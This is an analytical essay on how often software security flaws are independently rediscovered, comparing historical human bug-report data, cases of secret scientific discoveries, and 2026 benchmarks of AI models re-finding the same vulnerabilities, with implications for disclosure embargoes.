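| Highest single year | 19.6% (2016) | 16.3% |

The Android data came sorted by month, which may be why one edition gives the 13.9% figure for 60 days and the other gives it for one month.

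CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, identified the mistake within weeks. It looked up the 468 Chrome flaws that the July edition had counted as rediscovered and found that the vast majority were duplicates from Google's own automated testing. Google tests Chrome with a fuzzer called ClusterFuzz, which files its own bug reports and can report the same flaw several times. The blog estimated that only about 45 of the 468 were real rediscoveries, which would make the rediscovery rate 1.3%.

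Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the error in *What You See Is What You Get*. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the zero-days detected in use each year were rediscoveries of flaws held by the US National Security Agency (NSA), calling it at best a thought experiment. For the October edition, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, counted only reports from two different parties, and found 195 rediscovered flaws out of 1,798.

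The corrected 10.8% looks more trustworthy than the blog's 1.3%. The blog counted only duplicates with an official public identifier, but divided by all 3,397 flaws in the dataset. This count leaves out real rediscoveries that have no identifier, such as one listed in the October edition, which a researcher at a government-funded security centre and an independent researcher reported ten days apart.

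Some of the remaining disagreement is about what should count. The October edition includes cases in which ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same flaw, because an attacker could run a fuzzer too. That seems right, but it means some of the finders in these records were machines, so the baseline is for people using the automated tools of the time.

The October edition puts the rediscovery rate for OpenSSL at only 3.5%, or two flaws out of 57, at least partly because the records are incomplete. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could leak secret keys from web servers, within days of each other. Herr and colleagues note that OpenSSL credits only the Google researcher, so their count leaves out this well-known rediscovery. Other errors make rediscovery look more common than it is. In a post now on Flashpoint's website, the security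 company Risk Based Security reviewed Microsoft's credits and found what looked like one person reporting the same flaw through two reward programmes.

### Why the two studies disagree

The October edition puts the three-month rediscovery rate at 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, compared with RAND's 0.87%. The gap is still large if we use the 3.5% implied by RAND's survival estimate. Several differences in study design could explain it.

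The flaws came from different software. BUSBY kept flaws that were useful for attacking, spread over products from dozens of makers, some of them obscure. Chrome and Android are among the most heavily searched programs in the world, and Google pays for reports. When more people search the same code, each flaw in it is more likely to be rediscovered. BUSBY's flaws may also have been harder to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. Herr and colleagues' sample contains mostly high and critical flaws, so the rate for less severe flaws is probably higher than the one they measured.

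The studies also dated rediscovery differently. The makers' records use the day a second report arrives, while RAND could see rediscovery only when the flaw became public. If someone found one of BUSBY's flaws and told Microsoft, which took five months to repair it, RAND's data would show the secret lasting five months longer than it did, a serious distortion for a 90-day measure.

Duplicate reports may not be fully independent. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, which we wouldn't expect if people were finding flaws by chance at a steady rate. This is partly because easy flaws are found first and second reports become rare once a patch is out. But searchers also follow one another. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known researchers whose public successes against Microsoft's malware scanner would have shown anyone watching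 where to look next. A new tool or a conference talk can have the same effect.

That burst makes the makers' records hard to turn into a yearly rate. Chrome's 9.5% in three months would be about 33% in a year at the same pace, but 6.9 of the 9.5 percentage points came in the first month. Although the published figures are called yearly rates, most of the counting stopped when the patch appeared, so they are better read as the chance that a second finder reports the flaw before the patch is public.

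Read that way, these figures are closer to what a researcher with a 90-day embargo needs, and RAND's are closer to what a government with a stockpile needs. Before AI, a researcher should have expected a second report in perhaps 10 to 20% of cases for a heavily searched product. But those second finders all told the maker, so even a perfect count of duplicates wouldn't show what share of finders are dangerous. The security consultant Dan Guido told The Intercept that duplicates in reward programmes are not representative of the exploits people actually use.

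### Scientists keep finding the same things

Scientists have argued about rediscovery for much longer than programmers have, usually over who deserved credit. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries need explaining. He thought many discoveries appear to be single because a second scientist saw the first one's paper and dropped the work. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine.

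Merton's explanation was that a discovery becomes close to inevitable once the field has the necessary knowledge and tools. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that blind chance would produce much the same numbers. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one at random. On average there is one hand per apple, but the hands don't spread out evenly. The chance that k hands land on a given apple is close to exp(−1)/k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. So about 37% of the apples get no hand, 37% get exactly one, and 26% get more than one. (The 37% that nobody picks is the survival formula, exp(−Lt), with Lt equal to 1.)

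By coincidence the model gives 264 shared apples in 1,000, the same as the number of cases that Merton had, so the two sets can stand side by side:

| Discoverers | Merton's cases | Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The fit is good except for discoveries made by many people, which are far more common in real science than chance would produce. We would expect this if some discoveries are much easier than others, or if many people become able to make them at the same time. The fit also tests only the shape of the distribution. The 37% missed comes entirely from the model, because no one can count the discoveries that nobody made. That figure also assumes there are as many people as apples. With twice as many people, about 14% of the apples go unpicked, and more than one person reaches for 59% of them.

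The 26% understates the chance that a finder shares a discovery with someone else. Of the 1,000 people in the model, only 368 have an apple to themselves, so the chance that someone else has your apple is 63%. The two figures differ because an apple picked by several people counts once among apples but several times among people. There is a similar gap in the bug records. In the October edition, 12.7% of flaws had a second report. If each of those had just two finders, 22.5% of all finders shared their flaw with someone, and the real share is higher because some flaws had three or more. A finder who doesn't know whether he is the first should use the share of finders rather than the share of flaws.

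### Twenty years of nothing, then several teams at once

Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, seem to fit Merton's account better than Price's. Both arise from speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. If they aren't, the processor discards the results but leaves traces that an attacker can use to reconstruct data that should be off limits. Intel had sold processors vulnerable to Meltdown since about 1995, but nobody is known to have found the flaw for more than twenty years.

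Jann Horn of Google reported the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to the chip makers in June 2017. By December, teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology had also found Meltdown, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher and his collaborators had found Spectre. Anyone estimating the rate of discovery from the flaws' first two decades would have thought three or four finds in one year almost impossible.

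In the preceding years researchers had learnt to extract secrets from the traces that programs leave in a processor's memory cache, and several groups were extending those methods at the same time. In July 2017 another researcher, Anders Fogh, published a failed attempt at something very like Meltdown, which showed readers where to look. Engineers at large companies were also visibly rushing to add a defence to Linux that the Graz team had proposed for a different problem. So the later finds were probably not fully independent of the first. The embargo was due to end on 9 January 2018 but broke on 3 January, after outsiders had begun to work out from the Linux changes what the defence was for.

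The age of a flaw is thus poor evidence of how long it will stay hidden. Other people's recently learnt skills are better evidence, so someone who finds a flaw can ask whether the discovery relied on a method that is only a year or two old.

### Three secrets with known dates

No archive like BUSBY's exists for secret scientific discoveries, so the evidence comes from individual cases in which historians can date both the secret discovery and the public one. Three of the best cases come from cryptography and nuclear physics.

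James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, but he couldn't find a practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. Malcolm Williamson found a different method a few weeks later, and GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence world about the work.

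In America, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in November 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had a method equivalent to Cocks's by April 1977. Ellis's idea stayed ahead of the published work by almost seven years, Cocks's method by about three and a half, and Williamson's by less than three. But publication dates overstate how long the secret lasted, because Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had proposed a weaker scheme of the same type in 1974, and almost nobody paid attention.

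The most useful detail may be that Cocks solved the problem in an evening after GCHQ had been stuck on it for nearly four years. He was well suited to the work, and he knew both the question and that an answer should exist. This is a good example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

A second cryptographic secret lasted much longer. By 1974, the IBM team designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard knew about differential cryptanalysis. This technique attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and studying how the differences carry through. The team strengthened the cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had already known about it. He explained that publishing the reasons for their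 design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States would have lost its lead.

It is not obvious why this took 16 years when public-key cryptography took between three and seven. The shortage of academic cryptographers in the 1970s doesn't explain the difference, because it affected both. One possible reason is that the obvious cipher to practise on was the American standard, which IBM had already hardened, so anyone who tried a crude form of the attack on it would have got discouraging results. If so, hardening the cipher helped to hide the technique, even though the cipher was public.

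After nuclear fission was discovered in Germany in December 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues abroad to stop publishing on chain reactions. The effort collapsed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939. It had more success in 1940, when American journals began to hold back papers on fission, although the secrecy itself revealed some information.

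By then, Szilard and Enrico Fermi had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. Very pure graphite absorbs so few that a reactor can use it to slow neutrons and sustain a chain reaction. At Szilard's urging, they didn't publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in early 1941, but his graphite wasn't pure enough, and he concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway.

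Withholding the paper may have mattered less than people think when they cite this as secrecy's greatest success. Publication in 1940 might well have corrected Bothe's error, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out that impurities could explain the result, and some historians think the army passed over graphite because purifying it would have cost too much. The secret also held partly because a rival made a mistake, which nobody planning to withhold a finding can count on.

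The same silence also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov went to a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists in the field had stopped publishing about fission. He inferred correctly that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin in April. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had by then reported on the British project. Still, less than two years after the silence began, he had deduced from it that there was something to find, though the journals no longer contained the details.

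### Secrets that nobody can time

We know how long the GCHQ and IBM secrets lasted because somebody else published each discovery and the original holder later admitted to having had it, GCHQ in 1997 and IBM in 1994. A holder has little reason to reveal a secret that nobody has rediscovered, so secrets still being kept are missing from the record. The known lags therefore understate how long secrets typically last. Three cases are also too few for a meaningful average.

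RAND's data show how large this bias can be. For 63 of BUSBY's flaws, Ablon and Bogart knew both when BUSBY found them and when an outsider published them. Publication often came within a year of discovery, so someone who had only those 63 would conclude that secrets are short-lived. Including the flaws that were still secret gives a median lifetime of five years.

The survival method cannot correct for the opposite bias, which arises because some secrets end without anyone noticing. If a hostile agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws in its second year and used it quietly, RAND would still have counted the flaw as secret. According to several later accounts, the NSA already knew about differential cryptanalysis when IBM came across it. That would make IBM's find a rediscovery, and nobody outside the agency can say how much earlier the NSA's discovery was.

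A leak is one of the few ways to see a state's stockpile of software flaws without its consent. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released NSA attack tools that included five serious flaws. According to Herr and colleagues, someone else had already used one of the five, and the software's maker had patched it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, but the sample is only five flaws, and the leak does not show how long the NSA had held them or what else it had.

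## Do different AI systems find the same flaws?

Records of human searching reflect both how easy a flaw was to find and how many people were looking for it. An experiment can separate the two by giving several AI models the same code and the same number of tries, then counting the flaws that more than one model finds. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2026. In one, other models rediscovered nearly nine in ten of the flaws, while in another, fewer than a quarter were found by more than one model. Much of the gap comes from differences in how much help and how many tries the models got.

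### Re-finding what AI has already found

Someone whose AI system has just found a flaw mostly wants to know whether other systems can find it too. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that AISLE's system had already found in eight open-source programs, including OpenSSL. Five of the models were open-weight, which means anyone can download them and run them without the developer's control. The other five were small, fast models that OpenAI and Google sell.

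Each model received a vulnerable version of the program and the names of one to seven files to examine, including the one with the flaw, but no description of the flaw. It could report up to five problems per pass. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded the reports without being told which model had written them. It gave credit only if a report correctly identified the flawed code, the cause, the conditions for an attack and the harm. Every model made four passes over all 95 flaws.

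Four passes by the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 flaws in total. A mixture of one pass from each of the four leading models found slightly more, about 68 on average. All forty passes together found 84.

Simecek and colleagues ran the whole test twice, once with what they call context and once without. With context, a model first wrote a short briefing on what the code is for and where outsiders can send it data, and the searching model read this along with the files. Individual models gained little. Luna found 65 flaws either way, and across all 950 pairings of a model with a flaw, the number in which the model found the flaw rose from 493 to 514, which could be chance. The briefings made more difference to the number of flaws that every model missed, which fell from 16 to 11. They also left people with more reports to check, 4.1 for each flaw re-found instead of 3.4.

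The ten models strongly tended to find and miss the same flaws. If each had succeeded independently at its own average rate, we would expect all ten to find fewer than one flaw in common, and there would almost certainly be none that all ten missed. With context, all ten found 21 flaws and all ten missed 11. The published totals also imply that when one model found a flaw, another model picked at random also found it somewhere between 66% and 88% of the time, compared with 54% for a flaw picked at random from the set.

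Part of this agreement must come from the set-up, since all ten models used the same prompts and procedure, whereas rival organisations would use different ones. Some flaws are also easier to find than others. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, which many web applications use. Of the 11 that every model missed, nine were in C, the language OpenSSL is written in. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws and 31% of those in C.

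AISLE's staff and associates built this benchmark from the company's successes and have released the data so that others can check it. That selection would seriously bias a general survey of software, but it matters less here because a finder with an AI system wants to know about flaws that an AI system has already found.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, got a much lower figure from a similar design. They chose six flaws in operating systems and in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that public evidence links to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Three models each had three tries at each flaw, again given the right file, and people graded the answers. GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in none.

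The six successful attempts found only two of the flaws. All three of GPT-5.5's attempts at a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system succeeded, as did one of Claude's. That flaw is visible in one place, while several of the others depend on how distant parts of the code interact. The models submitted 53 reports, most of which described plausible problems elsewhere in the same file. While looking for a different flaw, GPT-5.5 once found one of the six that no model found when assigned to look for them.

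I don't think the two benchmarks conflict as much as their totals suggest.

All six Mythos-linked flaws are in low-level systems code, and GPT-5.5 re-found a third of them in three tries. That is close to the 31% of C flaws that the median cheap model re-found in four passes of HoF-Bench, although each try usually produced one report, while HoF-Bench allowed five per pass. With only three tries, a model that had an even chance of finding a flaw each time would still miss it one time in eight. Claude's result deserves particularly little weight, because the identifier that David and Gervais give for "Claude Opus 4.7" is claude-opus-4-20250514, which looks like a model from May 2025.

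### Being pointed at the right file

In practice, a rival would first have to find the right file. An experiment on ordinary programming errors shows that the added difficulty depends on how the rival searches. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 open-source programs as they stood on 1 January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Most of these bugs are not security flaws. Ten models then searched the old versions, and another model matched their reports to the list.

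When Paina and colleagues asked a model to check a whole program in one session, it found under 1% of the listed bugs. They then divided each program into small groups of files and ran a separate session on each group, without telling the models which groups contained bugs. The two models they tested both ways found nearly 8% with the second method. The cost of searching all 20 programs with GPT-5.6 Luna rose from about $1 to $15.

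Telling the AI system which file to examine therefore exaggerates the threat from a rival who asks one broad question about a program. It exaggerates the threat much less from a rival who can afford to examine every file, as many can at these prices.

### Searching with no hints at all

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave its models the least help. Seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, searched 12 core components of Windows without the source code or hints about where flaws might be. Each model had one long run per component. A report counted only if the model's demonstration crashed a fresh copy of Windows. GPT-6 Sol then judged whether the explanation fitted the crash and whether two reports described the same flaw, and people corrected some of its verdicts.

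The models searched a December 2025 version of Windows, and 70 of the distinct flaws they found still crashed the September 2026 version. Only 16 of these 70 were found by more than one model.

The overlap is larger when counted by finds instead of flaws, as it was with Price's apples. The seven models made 110 finds among those 70 flaws. Since 54 flaws were each found by only one model, the other 56 finds were of flaws that more than one model found. So when a model found one of these flaws, at least one other model also found it about half the time.

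Even that estimate of overlap may be too low for flaws in general. Microsoft had spent nine months repairing Windows, and the flaws that are easiest to find were probably the most likely to be fixed. Another 138 finds no longer worked in September, and Kim and colleagues traced them to 58 repairs. This hints at more overlap among the repaired flaws, though one repair can fix several different flaws.

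The repairs are themselves evidence of rediscovery. The models made 64 finds in the two most serious classes, and by September Microsoft had repaired the reported flaw itself in 48 of them. Anyone who had kept these finds secret since December would have lost three-quarters of them in nine months, far faster than BUSBY lost its exploits. The comparison is rough, because a flaw that several models found counts several times and because BUSBY's exploits were probably harder to find. Some models' training data may also have included information about a few of the repairs.

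Models often missed flaws in code they had inspected. For 77 of the 110 finds that still worked, another model had already inspected the same function, a self-contained block of code, without ever reporting a flaw there. In one case, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, reported a flaw in a function that all six other models had read early in their runs. It did so only after producing about ten times as much text as the others had when they read the function.

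Results from one run per model depend heavily on chance. Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Sol repeatedly with different analysis tools and found 76 more flaws that still worked in September and that no model had found in the main comparison. Of these, 58 appeared in only one run. Two organisations using the same model could therefore find quite different flaws.

### Flaws found every time and flaws found once

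Models are much more likely to find a bug that another model finds consistently, which explains how they can agree so much in one experiment and so little in another. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna many times on the same code, counted how many of nine runs found each listed bug, and checked how often other models found it. Other models found 5% of the bugs that Luna never found and 87% of those that it found in all nine runs. If the models' successes had fallen at random among bugs of the same type, the figure would have been between 12% and 17% regardless of how often Luna found the bugs.

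Even between runs of Luna, on average only 57% of the findings in one run turned up in another. Ten runs produced 27,737 reports, which Paina and colleagues reduced to 7,472 different findings by merging duplicates. They describe a stable core of findings that recur in most runs, plus a practically endless supply of rare ones.

Suppose, for example, that a system reports 100 flaws. Fifty are core flaws, and any similar system has a 90% chance of finding each of them in one run. The other fifty are lucky finds from a pool of thousands, and a similar system has a 1% chance of finding each of those. A second system will find about 45 of the core flaws and probably none of the lucky ones. The overlap is about 45%, even though the second system's chance of finding any given flaw on the list is either 90% or 1%.

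AI systems find security flaws with the same unevenness, although the evidence is less clear. In HoF-Bench, when a model found a flaw in at least one of its four passes, it missed that flaw in at least one other pass 62% of the time.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times with each of five set-ups of Anthropic's Claude models. They compared the results with those of a conventional scanner sold by their company, Snyk. That scanner gives the same results every time. Summed over the five set-ups, the models matched 158 of the scanner's findings, 134 of them in all five runs. The models also made 161 reports that the scanner did not. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

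The grading probably exaggerates that contrast. A report matched the scanner if it simply identified the right type of flaw in the right application. But two of the extra reports counted as the same only if they cited the same file and line, so if a model described one flaw twice and cited different lines, it would appear to have found two flaws, each found only once.

Models can also consistently report a flaw that doesn't exist. In all 25 scans of one application, they reported a database flaw in code that printed its input and never contacted a database. In another application, they reported a flaw in all 25 scans that the scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is real. Repetition shows only how readily models report a flaw, so a finder has to confirm by other means that the flaw is real before counting how often it recurs.

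### Agents agree with each other more than with people

Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs into 33 types and found that the models reported similar mixtures of types, while the maintainers' fixes had a different mixture. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up about 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the fixes. Failure to handle input that the program should accept made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that the mixtures differ because people notice failures when they use a program, whereas the models mostly read its code.

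The difference remains even among bugs of the same type, where the overlap between two Luna runs was a median of 6.3 times the overlap between a Luna run and the maintainers' fixes.

These results also give a rough estimate of how often maintainers find the same bugs as AI. About 7% of the models' reports matched something the maintainers fixed within 18 months. Other models judged about 85% of the reports to be valid, and a person checked a sample of those judgments. Maintainers therefore fixed about 8% of the real bugs in that time, or between 5% and 6% a year. The similarity to RAND's 5.7% is a coincidence, since RAND counted secret exploits and these are mostly everyday bugs. Maintainers may also know about some bugs and leave them unfixed. Still, a low rate of rediscovery by people is little assurance that a flaw found with AI will stay secret, because another AI system is much more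 likely to find it than a person is.

### Did the models already know the answers?

All 95 flaws in HoF-Bench were public by the time of the test, and so were the six linked to Mythos. A model might therefore have recalled a flaw from its training data instead of finding it, and Simecek and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Several models could then agree because they were trained on the same announcement, which would not exist for a secret flaw.

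Paina and colleagues checked whether the models relied on memory. Seven of the ten models had training data that ended at a known date within the 18 months of fixes, so a model that relied on memory should have done better on bugs that maintainers fixed early in that period. They found no reliable tendency for the models to do so. The other three models have no published end date and came out after the period ended, so the test could not rule out memory for them.

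In the Windows study, at most 27 of the 248 finds were of flaws whose repair could have been public before the model's training ended. For the four models with a published training end date, Kim and colleagues also compared success on flaws that Microsoft repaired before and after that date. They found no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out odds of success half as high or nearly twice as high for the later repairs. Memory therefore probably does not explain most of the overlap in these two experiments, but it may explain some of the high figure in HoF-Bench.

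### Estimating the risk for one flaw

A finder who has confirmed a flaw can estimate p, the chance that a single run finds it, by running a discovery system on the same code n more times. Each run should start fresh, with no mention of the flaw. If k of the n new runs find it, the estimate of p is k/n. The original run should be left out of the count because it succeeded by definition. This method follows from the link between repeated success and success by other models, but nobody has tested it on flaws that were actually secret.

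If rivals make r comparable runs a month, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^r, the same expression as for fuzzers, with runs in place of inputs:

| Chance per run (p) | 1 rival run a month | 20 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |

If a flaw turns up in nine runs out of ten, anyone with a similar system will probably find it in a single run. When a flaw rarely turns up, rivals' chance of finding it depends mostly on how many runs they make.

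A few runs are enough to recognise an easy flaw, but showing that a flaw is hard to find takes many more. If ten new runs all miss it, the true chance of finding it in one run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 600 misses in a row. PROBE's $15 search with Luna consisted of 740 sessions at about two cents each, so 600 sessions on one group of files would cost around $12. The same number would cost nearly $1,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, at its most expensive setting in that study.

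The estimate is rough even with plenty of runs, because rivals may use different models. Simecek and colleagues found that one model's repeated attempts to find the same flaw resemble each other more than independent attempts would, even after accounting for the model's strength and the flaw's difficulty. This means 600 misses by one model may all reflect a blind spot that another model lacks. It is better to spread the runs over several models and to repeat the test when a much stronger one comes out. The finder also has to decide how much of the code to show the model. Showing it only the flawed file estimates the chance that a rival already looking at that file would find the flaw, which is too high for a rival who has to search the whole program.

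The number of rival runs, r, is even harder to estimate. It can't be read from a benchmark, because the experimenters chose the programs and gave every model the same budget, while attackers choose targets for what they can gain. An obscure program may get no runs in a year, while hundreds of people may be searching OpenSSL in the same week. A finder can roughly estimate r by asking the program's maintainers how many reports they receive from people using AI, and how often two of those reports describe the same flaw.

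## How well did secrets about software flaws hold in 2026?

Maintainers see rediscovery directly, because the second report of a flaw usually reaches the same people as the first. In the spring of 2026, several wrote that second reports were arriving before they had repaired the flaw. Most gave no figures, and a second honest report doesn't by itself end a secret. When secrets did get out, other causes were involved, mainly the publication of the repair.

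### Second reports before the first repair

Much of the testimony comes from the Openwall mailing-list discussion that Jeremy Stanley started. In his first message, he described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using large language models. The next day, after Bachmeyer replied, Stanley added that his projects already capped embargoes at 90 days and that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

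Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, supported Bachmeyer's claim that others would find the same flaws. His team was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups that used language models while the first report was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, then told Bachmeyer and Lang that different groups were sending the kernel duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed other maintainers who seemed to agree with Bachmeyer, including those of three widely used programs that look up internet addresses. *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, an article from the Linux news site LWN, describes the same pattern and suggests that coordinated disclosure may disappear.

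Neither Lang nor Kroah-Hartman said what share of flaws were reported a second time, and the rediscovery rate depends heavily on that share. If one kernel flaw in twenty is reported again within five days, a typical flaw is rediscovered at a rate of about 3.7 times a year. If half are, the rate is about 51 times a year. Even the lower rate is about four times the rate at which people and fuzzers rediscovered Chrome flaws in the first month, before AI models could do this work, and over 60 times RAND's figure for a seller's stockpile.

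One participant in the thread doubted that the duplicates existed. ROI AI, a vendor Bachmeyer quotes in his reply, had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Even if that account is accurate, it is weak evidence, because a run of twelve reports without a duplicate would still happen about 7% of the time if a fifth of all such reports were duplicates. Bachmeyer also pointed out that many maintainers no longer answer AI-written reports, so hearing nothing back doesn't mean the report was new.

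ROI AI made a better point, that duplicates help in deciding what to fix first. Bachmeyer partly agreed, since a flaw that two groups find is probably easy to find, but he disagreed about secrecy. He saw a duplicate as a reason to drop the embargo and hurry, because working in private can itself delay the patch.

### Fifteen times as many duplicates

One of the few figures on duplicate reports comes from Google, which pays outside researchers who report flaws in its products. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many as in 2023. The average report is also three times as long, because researchers use AI to write reports as well as to find flaws.

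Google's 15-fold rise in duplicate reports is compatible with anything from no change in the rediscovery rate to a very large increase, because its announcement doesn't give the total number of reports. Suppose N reports fall at random on a pool of M flaws, with N much smaller than M. About N²/(2M) of the reports will repeat an earlier one, because each new report can match any of those before it. Four times as many reports on the same pool would therefore produce 16 times as many duplicates, but the chance that another researcher also reports a given flaw would rise only fourfold. If the total number of reports hadn't changed, that chance would have risen 15-fold. If the total had also risen 15-fold, the chance would be unchanged, because the pool of findable flaws must have grown as well.

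Some duplicates may also concern flaws that don't exist, because models can repeat each other's mistakes, as the Claude models did with their imaginary database flaw. The quality of reports varies widely. According to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of AI's effect on the search for software flaws, only about 5% of the reports received in 2025 by curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were real, compared with 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. But in 2026, curl's maintainer described a high volume of good reports.

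By March 2026, the Linux kernel's private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. That is about 12 to 35 times as many. The figures come from the maintainer Willy Tarreau, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. He said most of the new reports were solid, so invalid ones probably don't explain much of the increase.

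More people are certainly searching. Lbath and colleagues counted the finders credited in CVE records, the entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws. From January to October 2026 the records listed 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations that had never had one before. The number of records rose from 39,638 to 89,749. Since a flaw normally gets one record however many people report it, most of that growth must be flaws that nobody had published. New findings therefore increased alongside duplicates, and their increase was even more obvious. We would expect this from AI systems that find many of the same easy flaws but each find different rare ones.

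### The eleventh person to report a flaw

In April, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, told an online shop about a flaw that let anyone complete a purchase without paying. The shop replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder also cites a staff member who sorts such reports as saying that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow in waves within days.

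Ten earlier reports in six weeks is about one every four days. If there is one dishonest finder for every ten honest ones, we should expect one dishonest finder in those six weeks, and the chance of at least one is 63%. With one for every hundred, the chance is about 10%. Even when almost all finders are honest, there is a real risk that a thief will discover a flaw this easy to find if the owner takes more than a month to repair it.

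The case is extreme, and Anand chose it to make an argument. People don't write about the reports that turned out to be unique. The waves suggest that the ten finders were not working steadily and independently. A new model or a popular set of instructions could have led them all to the same code at once, as a conference talk used to do. A secret would then be most at risk in the days after such a release, and a monthly average would not show this.

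### Reporting in public from the start

On 17 May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" and called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He pointed to new kernel documentation that tells researchers to treat flaws found with AI tools as public and to report them directly to the maintainers of the affected code rather than to the private list.

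Torvalds was making two arguments, and the one about workload is stronger. People who report bugs to a private list can't see what others have sent, so researchers who run the same tools on the same code keep reporting the same bug. Tom's Hardware reports that maintainers were spending their time sorting these reports and pointing people to fixes merged weeks before. A report that arrives weeks after the fix shows that a second group could find the flaw, but it shouldn't count as evidence that embargoes fail, because the flaw was no longer secret.

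The claim that such bugs are never secret is too strong, since the duplicates came from honest finders. Suppose a private report leads to a fix in ten days, a public one leads to a fix in five, and a dangerous finder appears every 30 days on average. By the earlier comparison, users would be exposed for about 1.5 days with the private report and five with the public one, so private reporting is clearly better. Public reporting would be better only if dangerous finders appeared at least once every six days or so on average.

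But if a backlog of private reports means a fix takes 30 days, reporting privately leaves the flaw exposed for about 11 days, more than twice as long as reporting publicly. The kernel's rule may therefore be right for a project with more reports than it can handle, even if most of its AI-found flaws would have stayed secret for two weeks. A small project that gets one report a month doesn't have this reason to copy the rule.

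### Dirty Frag leaked through its own repair

The five-day embargo on Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw found by Hyunwoo Kim, failed within hours, and commentators often cite it as proof that AI has made embargoes hopeless. The Decoder says third parties "had independently discovered and published the same class of vulnerability". LWN was more cautious at the time, writing that nobody knew whether the third party had found the flaw independently or how it had come to publish.

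SiCk, who wrote one of the exploits, explained its origin the same day in a message to Openwall's list, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026). The repair was already in a public copy of the kernel's code. Brad Spengler, a well-known security researcher, had remarked publicly that it fixed the same kind of flaw as Copy Fail, the nine-year-old flaw that Taeyang Lee had found with AI. SiCk read the change, recognised what an attacker could do with the unrepaired version, and wrote an exploit. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know its date.

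So the exploit came from the maintainers' own repair, not from rediscovery. This account matches what iTnews had learnt about the developer it calls Trevor. James (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo who was replying for himself, accepted the explanation in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* and said that he had seen several people confused about it. SiCk had an obvious interest in not looking like someone who breaks embargoes, but anyone can check the public repair, and SiCk's page credits Kim with the discovery. However, SiCk vouches for only "at least one" of the exploits in circulation, so somebody else may have found the flaw another way.

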